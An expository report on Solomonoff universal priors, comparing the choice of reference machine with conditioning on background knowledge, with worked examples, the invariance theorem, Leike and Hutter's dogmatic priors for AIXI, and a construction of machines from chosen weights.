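# Universal Turing machine choice and conditioning on prior knowledge: are they equivalent ways to shape a Solomonoff prior?

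## What are a universal prior, a reference machine and background knowledge?

A Solomonoff prior is a probability distribution over sequences of zeros and ones. It gives positive probability to every pattern that a computer program can generate, and more to the patterns that short programs generate. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the 1960s as a general starting point for inductive inference, which here means predicting how a sequence will continue from what has come so far. The distribution depends on the computer that runs the programs, called the reference machine. Someone who already knows something about the problem can therefore build that knowledge into the prior by choosing a suitable machine. Alternatively, they can keep the machine fixed and condition on a record of the knowledge, as they would on any other data. Whether the two methods produce the same priors is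 a mathematical question that bears on a long dispute about how arbitrary the choice of machine is.

### The problem of the prior

Bayesian inference starts from a set of hypotheses and a prior, which assigns each hypothesis a probability before the data come in. Under Bayes' rule, the revised probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data, divided by the sum of these products over all hypotheses. The rule doesn't determine the prior. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) calls this the problem of the priors, and many Bayesians think it has no general solution. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) describes the mainstream view, on which a rational person must have coherent beliefs and revise them by Bayes' rule, with no further constraint on the prior.

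The old proposal to spread the prior evenly works for two hypotheses about a coin, say a chance of heads of 1/3 or of 2/3, but it has two difficulties with a continuous range. First, as Hutter (2007) explains in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, a prior that is even over the chance of heads is uneven over the square root of that chance, and there may be no reason to prefer either scale. Second, an even prior can give exact hypotheses zero probability. If the fraction of ravens that are black is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the hypothesis that it is exactly 1 has a prior probability of zero, and no number of black ravens will raise it.

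Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, instead used Turing machines, which are idealised computers with a finite set of instructions and unlimited tape. In one of the paper's models, a sequence's prior probability depends on the lengths of the inputs, or programs, that make a universal Turing machine print it. Every sequence that some program can print gets a positive probability, and shorter programs contribute more to that probability than longer ones. The paper was exploratory, and Solomonoff acknowledges in the abstract that it has few rigorous results.

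Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, gave the universal prior its rigorous form in 1970 and 1971. Solomonoff had considered a weighted average of all computable probability distributions, but any program that lists only computable distributions leaves some out. Levin used a slightly wider class that a program can list, and much of the subject's vocabulary comes from that change.

### Machines and hypotheses

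Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, define a **monotone machine** as a Turing machine that reads its input and writes its output from left to right, and can never take back a bit it has printed. For example, a monotone machine might read a bit, print it twice and move on to the next. The input is the machine's program. To get a prior from the machine, we choose each bit of the program by tossing a fair coin.

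A **universal machine**, written U, can imitate every monotone machine. If all monotone machines are listed as T_1, T_2, T_3 and so on, each machine T_i can be given a code word I(i). When the input is I(i) followed by a program p, U prints what T_i would print on p alone. For example, if T_2 copies its input to its output and has the code word 10, then U prints 0110 on the input 100110. The code words have to be self-delimiting, meaning that no code word is the beginning of another, so that U can tell where the code word ends and the program begins. One way to do this, described in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, is to put the length of a machine's description before the description itself. A **reference machine** is the universal machine that someone has chosen.

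The **Solomonoff prior**, M_U(x), is the probability that U prints an output that begins with the string x when its input bits are coin flips. A given program of k bits comes up with probability 2^(-k), so M_U(x) is the sum of 2^(-k) over all the minimal programs for x, those that no longer produce x if their last bit is removed. If the inputs that lead to x are the ones that begin with 010 or 1100, then M_U(x) = 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16. Once x has appeared, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M_U(x1)/M_U(x).

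Probability can be lost when a program stops printing. Suppose a machine prints zeros forever if its first input bit is 0, and prints a single 1 and nothing more if that bit is 1. Outputs that begin with 1 have probability 1/2, but 10 and 11 both have probability zero. A **semimeasure** is a probability assignment in which the probabilities of x0 and x1 may add up to less than the probability of x, but never to more, and the total probability may be less than 1. Neth mentions an interpretation in which the missing 1/2 in the example is the probability that the sequence ends.

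A quantity is **lower semicomputable** if a program can approximate it from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value but come without any guarantee of how close they are. For example, a program can approximate M_U(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(-k) for each new minimal program of k bits that prints x. No general method can tell whether a program that has not yet printed x will do so later, so nobody can put a useful bound on the remaining error. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, name incomputability as the main drawback of the prior.

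A **hypothesis** about a sequence is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. For example, the hypothesis "every bit is a fair coin flip" gives probability 2^(-n) to each string of n bits. The hypothesis "the sequence is the binary expansion of pi" gives probability 1 to every beginning of that expansion and 0 to every other string. When a monotone machine is fed coin flips, its output probabilities form a hypothesis, and every hypothesis arises this way from some monotone machine, apart from a technicality about the empty string. The copying machine, for instance, yields the fair-coin hypothesis. A list of all monotone machines is therefore also a list of all hypotheses, with many repetitions, because different machines can have the same output probabilities.

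### How code lengths become prior weights

Every input that makes U print anything consists of a code word I(i) and a program p, and it splits into those two parts in only one way. This makes it possible to sort the programs in the sum for M_U(x) by code word. The length of the whole input is the length of I(i) plus the length of p, so its contribution to the sum is 2^(-length of I(i)) times 2^(-length of p). All programs with the same code word share the first factor. Once that factor is outside the bracket, the terms left inside add up to the probability that T_i, fed coin flips, prints an output that begins with x. Writing P_i(x) for this probability gives

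M_U(x) = sum over i of 2^(-length of I(i)) × P_i(x).

Wood and colleagues prove the formula in this form. It has the same form as an ordinary Bayesian average, which sums, over all hypotheses, the prior probability of each hypothesis times the probability of the data under it. The factor 2^(-length of I(i)) takes the place of the prior probability, so code lengths are another way of writing prior probabilities.

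The **weight** of a hypothesis is its share of the prior probability. A three-bit code word contributes a weight of 1/8, and if several machines produce the same hypothesis, their contributions add up. By Kraft's inequality, the contributions of self-delimiting code words never sum to more than 1, so they can serve as prior probabilities. A **universal mixture** is any weighted sum over all hypotheses with positive, lower semicomputable weights. The formula shows that every Solomonoff prior is a universal mixture, and Wood and colleagues prove the converse.

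### A small calculation

Suppose U uses the code word 0 for a machine that prints only zeros, 10 for the copying machine, and 110 for a machine that prints 01 repeatedly forever. The code words of all other machines begin with 111, so their total weight is at most 1/8. The table omits them to keep the arithmetic short.

| Hypothesis | Code word | Weight | Probability of 0 | Probability of 00 | Probability of 01 |
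|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only zeros | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 10 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Alternating | 110 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | | 3/4 | 9/16 | 3/16 |

If the first bit is 0, the probability that the second is also 0 is 9/16 divided by 3/4, which is 3/4. If the first and third machines exchange code words, so that "only zeros" has 110 and "alternating" has 0, the sums for 00 and 01 swap and the probability of a second 0 drops from 3/4 to 1/4. The hypotheses and the evidence, a single 0, stay the same. Only the code words change, and the designer of U can assign them freely.

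A weight of 2^(-k) is usually counted as k bits. Ten bits correspond to a weight of about one in a thousand, and twenty bits to about one in a million. Counting in bits turns multiplication into addition and puts priors and evidence on one scale. A hypothesis with a weight of 2^(-k) that gives the data a probability of 2^(-m) has a total of k + m bits. With the original code words and the data 0101, the total is 2 + 4 = 6 bits for the fair coin and 3 + 0 = 3 bits for the alternating hypothesis. The difference of 3 bits makes the alternating hypothesis 2^3 = 8 times as probable as the coin.

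These bits correspond to actual storage. Solomonoff (2009) points out in *Algorithmic Probability* that arithmetic coding, a compression method, can store a text in about m bits if a prediction model gives the text a probability of 2^(-m). The sum k + m is then roughly the size of a compressed file that includes the model. The length k of I(i) also limits how much a person can lose by giving hypothesis i too little weight. The loss on each prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that actually came, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Because M_U(x) is never smaller than 2^(-k) × P_i(x), someone who predicts with M_U loses at most k bits more than someone who used hypothesis i from the start, on any sequence of any length. Sterkenburg shows that this kind of bound holds for Bayesian mixtures in general.

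A related measure is **K(x)**, the Kolmogorov complexity of x: the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x. A string of a million ones has a small K, while a string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million. **K(x|y)** is the length of the shortest such program when it is given y as an extra input. If y is a copy of x, K(x|y) is only a few bits. Hutter gives the example of a sequence that repeats one detailed image forever. If the image takes about a million bits to describe, so does the hypothesis that the sequence repeats it, but someone who already has the image needs very few bits to describe the hypothesis. Hutter recommends giving each hypothesis H a weight of 2^(−K(H)). K also depends on the reference machine, but by the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes K by at most a **compiler constant**, the length of a program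 that makes one universal machine imitate another.

### Two places to put what one knows

**Background knowledge** is whatever a person knows before the data arrive. The **background string** b is that knowledge written as a string of n bits, such as an encoded physics textbook or weather record.

Solomonoff came to think that background knowledge belongs in the machine. In his 2009 account, he recalls that he had long considered the dependence on a reference machine a serious flaw and had looked for an objective machine to remove it. When he believed he had found one, he realised that he had no use for it, because it gave him no way to include what he already knew. He compares a physician who draws on experience with patients to one who goes strictly by the book. The second is easier to defend in court, but Solomonoff would rather be treated by the first. He suggests adding definitions to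 the machine's programming language, since much scientific knowledge takes that form. Adding a definition shortens the programs that use it, and so raises the weight of the hypotheses those programs describe.

A language can just as easily favour odd hypotheses. Neth observes that in Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On a machine with different primitive operations, the second program can be shorter. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Both gruesome and natural machines meet the definition of a universal machine.

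Hutter would instead leave U unchanged, write down all the relevant knowledge, and supply the text either on an extra input tape or as the start of the sequence to be predicted. To apply the second option to the toy machine, let b be 01 and let the new data continue from there. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to 01, then divides by the sum of these products, 3/16. The weight of the alternating hypothesis rises from 1/8 to 2/3. Exchanging the code words also favoured this hypothesis, but raised its weight only to 1/2.

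This report asks whether changing the reference machine and conditioning on background knowledge can always reproduce each other's effects. Given a machine U and a background string b, is there a machine V whose unconditional prior agrees with U's prior conditioned on b? And given two machines U and V, is there a string b such that U's prior conditioned on b agrees with V's unconditional prior? "Agrees" can mean equality for every string x or equality up to a constant factor, and the answers may depend on which is meant. A change that takes a few bits by one method could also take many by the other.

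Whether the two are equivalent matters because Sterkenburg reports that dependence on the machine is widely seen as a main challenge to Solomonoff's theory. If every choice of machine amounts to conditioning on some text, then the supposedly arbitrary machine is only hidden background knowledge. Two people with different machines would differ as two people with different educations do, and one could ask which text a machine stands for and whether that text is true. If instead some machines match no possible text, then choosing one of them is a commitment that no body of evidence could express, and a critic may fairly ask what justifies it. Even complete equivalence would leave the choice of a starting machine open, because conditioning needs a prior to work on, and that prior comes from a machine too.

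## How much does the choice of machine matter?

Two people with different reference machines can make opposite predictions from the same data, as swapping code words in the toy machine showed. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which puts a constant limit on how far two universal machines can disagree about any string. Enough data will usually outweigh that constant, but how much this helps depends on how large the constant is and whether the data that would settle a disagreement ever arrive.

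### The invariance theorem

Take two universal machines, U and V. Since U can imitate every monotone machine, it has a code word for V. Let c be the length of that code word, which is the compiler constant for running V on U. Now let p be the shortest self-delimiting program that makes V print x, so that p is K_V(x) bits long. If U reads the code word for V and then p, it prints x too. That input has c + K_V(x) bits, and the shortest program for x on U cannot be longer, so

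K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

V also has a code word of length d for U, so the same argument gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + d. The two complexities of a string therefore differ by at most the larger of c and d. Neither code word depends on x, so this bound is the same for every string, however long.

The same code word gives a bound for priors. V is itself a monotone machine, so it has its own term in the sum for M_U(x), and that term is 2^(-c) × M_V(x). None of the other terms is negative. Therefore, for every string x,

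M_U(x) ≥ 2^(-c) × M_V(x).

If c is 20 and V gives a string a probability of one half, U gives it a probability of at least about one in two million. One semimeasure **dominates** another if, for some positive constant, it gives every string at least that constant times the probability the other gives it. Following Levin, Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018) calls a lower semicomputable semimeasure universal if it dominates all the others. Any two universal semimeasures therefore dominate each other.

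Dominance restricts single predictions much less than it restricts the probabilities of whole strings. The probability that U gives to a 1 after x is M_U(x1)/M_U(x). Dominance in one direction bounds the numerator from below, and in the other it bounds the denominator from above, so together they imply only that U's probability for the 1 is at least 2^(-(c+d)) times V's. If c and d are both 10, V might give the next 1 a probability of one half while U gives it one in two million.

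Such disagreements can raise U's total logarithmic loss on any sequence at most c bits above V's. The earlier bound applies because V's prior is one of the hypotheses in U's mixture.

### What a change of machine costs a predictor

Hutter measures the error of a prediction by its squared Hellinger distance from the true probabilities. For a binary sequence, this is the squared difference between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities of a 0, plus the same quantity for a 1. If the next bit is decided by a fair coin and the prediction gives a 1 probability 0.6, the error is about 0.01. If the next bit is certain to be 1 and the prediction is one half, the error is about 0.59.

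Suppose that a computable probability distribution P generates the sequence, and that P has weight w in the prior M. Hutter's bound is that the expected sum of all these distances, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most ln(1/w). The proof goes as follows:

- At each step, the distance is no larger than the expected value, under P, of the logarithm of P's probability for the next symbol divided by M's.
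- Over time, these logarithms add up to the logarithm of P(x)/M(x) for the whole string x.
- By dominance, M(x) is at least w × P(x), so P(x)/M(x) is never more than 1/w.

The effect of changing the machine follows from the same steps. If P has weight w in V's prior, then M_U(x) ≥ 2^(-c) × M_V(x) ≥ 2^(-c) × w × P(x). With U in place of V, the bound becomes

expected sum of distances ≤ ln(1/w) + c × ln 2.

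Each bit of the compiler constant therefore adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the error bound. This allows for 68 predictions of 0.6 when the truth is a fair coin, or a little more than one prediction of 0.5 when the outcome is certain. According to Hutter, the chance that the actual total error exceeds the bound, ln(1/w), by 10 or more is below one per cent.

Since the expected sum is finite, the distances shrink to zero with probability 1. Sterkenburg states this as a theorem: if a computable distribution generates the data, the predictions of every Solomonoff prior converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Predictions from U and V therefore converge to each other.

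### How large compiler constants are

Hutter writes that the compiler constant between natural universal machines is of "reasonable size". He gives 100 as an example, perhaps even 2^30, but not 2^500. A program of 2^30 bits takes up about 134 megabytes, so this range covers anything from one line of code to a large software package. Hutter also accepts that, as a result, predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical compiler.

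The invariance theorem also implies that the constant c is at least K_U(x) − K_V(x) for every x. If V can describe some string in far fewer bits than U, the code word for V on U must therefore be long. Hutter's example is an image that needs a million bits on an ordinary machine U. If V has the image built in and prints it from a 20-bit program, the code word for V on U has at least 999,980 bits. Hutter gives a similar limit for weights. A computable rule for weighting hypotheses can improve on the weight 2^(-K(H)) of a hypothesis H by at most about as many bits as the shortest program for the rule.

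V can imitate U using very few extra bits, because V's designer can reserve a 10-bit code word for U, whatever else V contains. Someone who predicts with V then loses at most 10 bits more than someone who uses U, on any sequence, even if the image never appears. If the data consist of the image repeated over and over, V's user loses nearly a million fewer bits than U's user.

Almost all of that loss occurs while the image appears for the first time, because U mispredicts about half of its bits. Afterwards U predicts nearly as well as V. Hutter also gives a bound for this situation. After the first n bits x of a sequence, the expected sum of the remaining distances is at most (K(P|x) + K(n)) × ln 2, plus a constant. Once x contains the image, K(P|x) is small. Even a very large compiler constant can therefore matter only briefly if the data supply the information the machine lacked.

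### Disagreement on short sequences

A small example with three hypotheses and two machines, A and B, shows what the theorem permits before the decisive data arrive. A real Solomonoff prior would also spread some weight over all the other hypotheses in a universal class, which would change the numbers.

| Hypothesis | Weight on A | Weight on B | Probability of ten zeros | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
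|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros forever | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten zeros, then ones | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/1024 | 1/2 |

For the first ten symbols the two machines make identical predictions. "Zeros forever" and "ten zeros, then ones" agree about all of these symbols, and their combined weight is 9/16 on both machines. After ten zeros the fair coin has almost dropped out, because it gave them a probability of only 1/1024. The probability of another zero is now

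- on A: (1/2 + 1/8192) / (1/2 + 1/16 + 1/4096) ≈ 0.89
- on B: (1/16 + 1/8192) / (1/16 + 1/2 + 1/4096) ≈ 0.11.

The ten observations do not reduce the machines' disagreement about the eleventh symbol. If that symbol is a zero, it refutes "ten zeros, then ones", and both machines give another zero a probability of at least 0.999. If it is a one, it refutes "zeros forever", and both machines are just as confident of more ones. The machine that predicted the eleventh symbol badly has incurred about 3 bits more loss than the other, which matches the factor of 8 between the weights 1/2 and 1/16.

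The example works with any number in place of ten. If a designer gives a weight of 1/2 to "a million zeros, then ones", the machines will give different predictions for the symbol after the millionth. For any amount of data, some pair of universal machines will still give sharply different predictions for what comes next. Neth makes this point against the appeal to convergence, arguing that a theorem about the limit gives no reason to think, after a finite number of green emeralds, that the next one will be green rather than grue.

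The choice of machine can also cause many wrong predictions. Suppose a designer picks 300 positions in the sequence. The hypothesis that zeros turn to ones at the first of these gets 8/9 of the weight, the hypothesis that they turn at the second gets 8/9 of what remains, and so on. The designer gives the weight left after all 300, about 2^(-951), to the prior of an ordinary universal machine. Every hypothesis keeps a positive weight, so this is a universal mixture, and by Wood and colleagues' theorem some universal machine has it as its prior.

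On a sequence of zeros, this machine predicts a change at each of the 300 positions with a probability of about 8/9. Each prediction is wrong and loses about 3.17 bits. The losses total about 951 bits, the length of the machine's code word for the ordinary machine. Invariance limits the number of these errors, but the designer can place them arbitrarily far apart.

Milder cases occur even when nobody designs the machine to cause trouble. Hutter shows that after n ones in a row, the probability of a zero is 2^(-K(n)), up to a constant factor. A number such as 2^20 has a short description, so the predictor gives a zero more probability after 2^20 ones than after a typical number of similar size. Hutter calls such numbers "magic" and thinks the behaviour is odd but not absurd, since software engineers did expect trouble on 1 January 2000. Which numbers are magic depends on the machine, because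 K(n) does, and on machine B of the example ten is one of them.

### Disagreement in the limit

The predictions of two machines do not necessarily end up agreeing on every sequence. Sterkenburg wrote in 2016 that two Solomonoff priors are "asymptotically equivalent", but in 2018 he called the statement careless and corrected it.

The probabilities that two machines assign to whole strings need not converge, even when their predictions of the next symbol do. Suppose one machine gives a weight of 0.9 to "only zeros" and another gives 0.9 to "only ones". If the sequence is all zeros, the first machine gives every initial part of it a probability of at least 0.9, while the second gives each part at most 0.1.

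Sterkenburg proves that for every universal machine U there is another universal machine V and an infinite sequence on which the next-symbol predictions of U and V do not converge to each other. This cannot hold for every pair of universal machines. If two machines on U's list have the same output probabilities, exchanging their code words gives a different universal machine with exactly the same prior. The proof uses a construction by Hutter and the mathematician Andrej Muchnik, who found a sequence that passes every effective test of randomness, yet on which the predictions of some Solomonoff prior fail to converge.

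This result is compatible with the bound on total loss. Two predictors can keep disagreeing while their total losses stay within a constant of each other, because neither stays ahead. For a while U assigns more probability to the symbols that come, then V does, and the gains and losses offset each other indefinitely. Dominance limits the running total of these gains and losses, but the individual terms can still vary.

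Sterkenburg contrasts this with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's inductive rules, which predict from observed frequencies as if a few imaginary observations had come before the real ones. After 7 ones in 10 symbols, a rule with one imaginary observation of each symbol gives a probability of 8/12, or 0.67, that the next symbol is 1. A rule with five of each gives 12/20, or 0.60. After 700 ones in 1,000 symbols, the rules give 0.700 and 0.698. The imaginary observations matter less as real data accumulate, so any two of these rules converge on every sequence. The invariance of Solomonoff's priors is weaker in this respect.

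A good reply to the non-convergence theorem is that the predictions of both U and V converge to the truth with probability 1 under any computable distribution. The sequences on which U and V fail to agree therefore have probability zero under every computable distribution. No program can print such a sequence, because the distribution that gives it probability 1 would then be computable, and both machines would converge on it. Neth accepts the reply and adds that convergence theorems in Bayesian statistics generally allow exceptions of probability zero. The exceptional sequences are no practical concern for someone who believes that a computable process generates the data.

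### Computable approximations

The reply relies on the full Solomonoff prior, which nobody can compute. The usual answer is to approximate it, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time and using the programs found so far. Neth argues that using an approximation undermines the appeal to convergence.

The argument begins with a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Let p be any computable probability distribution over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that gives every finite string a positive probability. The construction starts a sequence with 0, then adds one symbol at a time. It adds a 1 if p gives less than one half probability to a 1 coming next, and a 0 otherwise. Each symbol after the first therefore has probability at most one half under p, so the whole sequence has probability zero. Since p is computable, a program can print this sequence. Every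 computable prior therefore gives probability zero to some computable sequence.

Two approximations can have different blind spots of this kind. Neth's example uses the fair-coin distribution, for which Putnam's construction yields an endless sequence of zeros. Another computable distribution can give that sequence probability 1. If the data are all zeros, the second distribution gives each next zero probability 1, while the fair-coin distribution always gives it one half. Even after a thousand zeros, the probability that only zeros will follow is 1 under the second distribution and 0 under the fair-coin distribution.

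Solomonoff priors avoid this because each dominates the other, so neither can give probability zero to anything to which the other gives positive probability. Computable priors have no such guarantee. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if a prior p gives positive probability to an event that another prior q rules out, then p also gives positive probability to the two priors moving towards complete disagreement as they learn from the same data. One could accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, but they would then all rule out the same computable sequences in advance, and the point of Solomonoff's prior was to rule out none. Neth concludes that its defenders must give up either guaranteed convergence or practical use.

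The dilemma is sound as an argument about guarantees, but it proves less about any particular pair of approximations. Neth requires only that an approximation be a computable probability distribution, however it is produced. The fair-coin distribution meets that requirement, although few would call it a good approximation to a Solomonoff prior.

Suppose instead that two people share a computable list of computable distributions and differ only in the positive weights they assign. Each person's mixture dominates every distribution on the list, so by Hutter's bound, if the true distribution is on the list, both mixtures converge to it and hence to each other. The serious risk is that the lists differ, which can happen when programs have a time limit. One machine takes extra time to simulate another, so a program that finishes within the limit on one may not finish on the other.

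### Agents that act on the prior

So far, the predictor's output has had no effect on the data it receives. In the example with ten zeros, the eleventh symbol arrives whatever the machines predict, and it corrects the one that was wrong. An agent's actions can affect what it observes, so it may never see the symbol that would correct it.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no invariance theorem holds for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected discounted future reward, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its prior is a universal mixture over its hypotheses, which are computable environments that assign probabilities to observations and rewards given the actions taken.

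The proof constructs what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. Start with an ordinary universal mixture Q and any computable policy, meaning a rule that picks an action after every possible history. The policy can be as foolish as one likes. Next, define an environment N that behaves exactly like Q as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, N gives a reward of 0 at every step from then on. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. Finally, choose a small positive number ε and form the new prior

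Q' = 1/2 × N + ε/2 × Q.

Q' still contains Q with a positive weight, so every computable environment keeps a positive weight, and Q' is also a universal mixture.

Now consider an agent that has followed the policy so far. Q and N gave the same probability to everything it has seen, so its experience cannot count for or against N. By Bayes' rule, N's share of the posterior probability is

(1/2) / (1/2 + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε)

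after any such history, and it never changes. With ε = 0.01, the agent is permanently 99 per cent sure that departing from the policy leads to hell. The expected reward from departing is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is just under 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. As long as the policy itself promises more than 0.01, the agent follows it.

Suppose an agent has two levers. Pulling the left one always gives a reward of 0.1, pulling the right one always gives 0.9, and the policy is always to pull the left one. A single pull of the right lever would refute N, because N assigns probability zero to any reward after a departure from the policy. But the agent believes that this pull would almost certainly end all future reward, so it keeps pulling the left lever forever. Leike and Hutter describe a similar failure in a prediction task. If the policy gets only every third bit right, an agent with the matching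 dogmatic prior does worse than random guessing.

The convergence theorems still hold here. AIXI's estimate of its future reward converges with probability 1 to the correct value along the actions it takes. In the example, it learns that the left lever gives a reward of 0.1. The theorems do not extend to actions the agent never tries, so its estimates for those actions still depend on its prior.

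A second construction in the paper makes the agent indifferent between all its actions. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and only rewards in its first m steps count. Leike and Hutter define a universal machine that uses the first m bits of its random program as a mask. At each step where the mask has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before the environment receives it. Since the mask is random, either action reaches the environment as 0 or 1 with equal probability. All actions then have the same expected reward, so the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

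These results also affect a measure of intelligence that Hutter developed with Shane Legg, which scores a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same machine as the measure, but with a dogmatic prior it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

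An agent can perform badly because of its choice of machine even when the compiler constants are small. Leike and Hutter calculate upper bounds on these constants for the machines in their proofs. Running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes roughly −log2(ε) extra bits, or about 7 when ε is 0.01. Running the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one takes about as many bits as it takes to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε. For a simple policy such as "always pull the left lever", both numbers can be small. A pure predictor that switched between these two machines would lose only a few bits in total, whereas an agent could lose nearly all the reward it could have earned. Leike and Hutter therefore call for a more natural choice of machine, although earlier attempts to find one have failed.

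"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" attributes AIXI's failure under a bad choice of machine to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts future rewards has to start earning them early, when it still relies heavily on its prior, so the prior determines what it learns. The problem disappears in some restricted classes of environments where no mistake is permanent, provided the agent looks further and further ahead. For computable environments in general, Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp, an agent that explores deliberately. Its expected reward approaches the best achievable value on average over time, whichever universal machine defines its prior, but it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

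## Which weightings of hypotheses can a machine express?

Swapping two of the toy machine's code words changed the weights of two hypotheses, but a single code word can only contribute a power of 1/2. Someone's prior knowledge might justify other weights, such as 1/3 for the fair coin. Wood and colleagues proved that every universal mixture is the prior of some machine, so a designer can choose any positive, lower semicomputable weights that sum to at most 1.

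Earlier proofs had connected Solomonoff priors to universal mixtures only up to constant factors, so the two could still differ greatly on particular strings. Wood and colleagues proved that the two classes are identical except in the probability they give the empty string. A Solomonoff prior gives it probability 1, because every output begins with the empty string. A universal mixture gives it less than 1, because the mixture includes hypotheses whose total probability is below 1.

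The earlier calculation, which sorted programs by code word and turned a code word of k bits into a weight of 2^(-k), proves one direction. We prove the converse by constructing the machine from the weights.

### From weights to code words

Suppose a designer has chosen a weight for every hypothesis. Since the weights are lower semicomputable, a program can produce rising estimates of each one. If the program rounds the estimates down to finite binary fractions, every rise is a sum of powers of two. For example, a rise from 1/4 to 7/16 is 3/16, or 1/8 + 1/16. For each power 2^(-k), the designer reserves a new k-bit code word for a machine that produces the hypothesis. A hypothesis may have infinitely many code words, and their contributions add up to exactly the chosen weight.

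The designer must choose code words without knowing which lengths will be needed later, and no code word may be the beginning of another. Suppose the first two must have two bits each, and the designer picks 00 and 10. If the third must have one bit, neither 0 nor 1 is available, although the three weights add up to only 1. Picking 00 and 01 would have left the code word 1 free.

The Kraft-Chaitin theorem guarantees that a program can always pick suitable code words if the weights sum to at most 1. The program can track the unused blocks, each made up of all the strings with a given beginning, and take each code word from the smallest block that is large enough. The unused blocks then always have different sizes. If all of them were too small for a weight of 2^(-k), their total size would be less than 2^(-k), so adding that weight would bring the sum of the weights above 1.

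The machine U uses these code words, so its prior is the chosen mixture. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, points out a gap in the proof that U is universal. The construction requires only one machine per hypothesis, but a universal machine must imitate every machine, including different machines with the same output probabilities. The designer can close the gap by including any universal machine V. Its prior M_V is a lower semicomputable semimeasure and therefore one of the hypotheses, so V can serve as the machine for that hypothesis. U can then imitate any machine through V.

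### An example with three chosen weights

Suppose a designer wants weights of 3/8 for "only zeros", 1/3 for the fair coin and 1/6 for the alternating sequence 0101..., which leaves 1/8 for everything else. In powers of two,

- 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8
- 1/3 = 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...
- 1/6 = 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + ...

The code words in the table have the right lengths, and none is the beginning of another.

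| Hypothesis | Weight | Code words |
|---|---|---|
| Only zeros | 3/8 | 00, 010 |
| Fair coin | 1/3 | 10, 1110, 111110, ... |
| Alternating | 1/6 | 110, 11110, 1111110, ... |
| All others | 1/8 | 011, then a code word of V |

If the input begins with 1, the machine reads up to the first 0. If that 0 is in an even position, the machine copies the rest of the input to its output, and otherwise it prints 0101... forever. If the input begins with 011, the machine runs an ordinary universal machine V on the bits that follow.

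Without V's share, the probability of 0 is 3/8 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 17/24 and the probability of 00 is 3/8 + 1/12 = 11/24. After one 0, the probability of another is therefore 11/17, or about 0.65. A predictor that uses this machine instead of V has at most 3 bits more loss, because the code word 011 is 3 bits long.

The totals come out slightly above the targets because V also gives the three hypotheses some weight. If V gives "only zeros" a weight of 1/16, its total is 3/8 + 1/128. The designer can correct this by reducing the weight reserved directly for "only zeros" by 1/128. Even then, the weights behind a prior are not unique. The predictions are the same whether part of the last 1/8 is counted as the weight of the single hypothesis M_V or divided among the hypotheses that M_V averages.

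Sterkenburg uses this freedom against an argument for Hutter's preferred weights, 2^(-K(i)) for the hypothesis with number i. Hutter had called them optimal because, up to a constant factor, they are at least as large as any other lower semicomputable weights. The mixture with these weights is itself a hypothesis, so every universal mixture gives it a positive weight. Dividing that weight among its components gives each hypothesis at least a constant times 2^(-K(i)). One can therefore write every universal mixture with weights that are optimal in Hutter's sense, so this optimality gives no reason to prefer one prior to another. The objection depends on ignoring constant factors, as Hutter's definition of optimality does, so it doesn't settle whether some priors have better constants for the problems a person cares about.

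### What no universal machine can express

Every universal machine gives every hypothesis a positive weight, because it has a code word, however long, for every monotone machine. Someone who is certain that a sequence will not consist only of zeros can lower the weight of "only zeros" to 2^(-1000), but not to zero. Rules that are not lower semicomputable, such as a coin whose chance of heads is an uncomputable number, are not on the list of hypotheses, so no choice of code words can give them a weight.

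A machine also cannot express weights that no program can approximate from below. Suppose a designer wants hypothesis i to have a weight of 2^(-i) if the i-th computer program eventually halts, and half of that if it runs forever. A machine can express these weights, because a program can start each one at the lower value and double it if the i-th program halts. It cannot express the reverse rule, which gives hypothesis i the higher weight if the i-th program runs forever. A program could raise the estimate for i above the lower value only after establishing that the i-th program never halts, and no general method can establish this. A designer could still write the answers for any finite number of programs into the machine.

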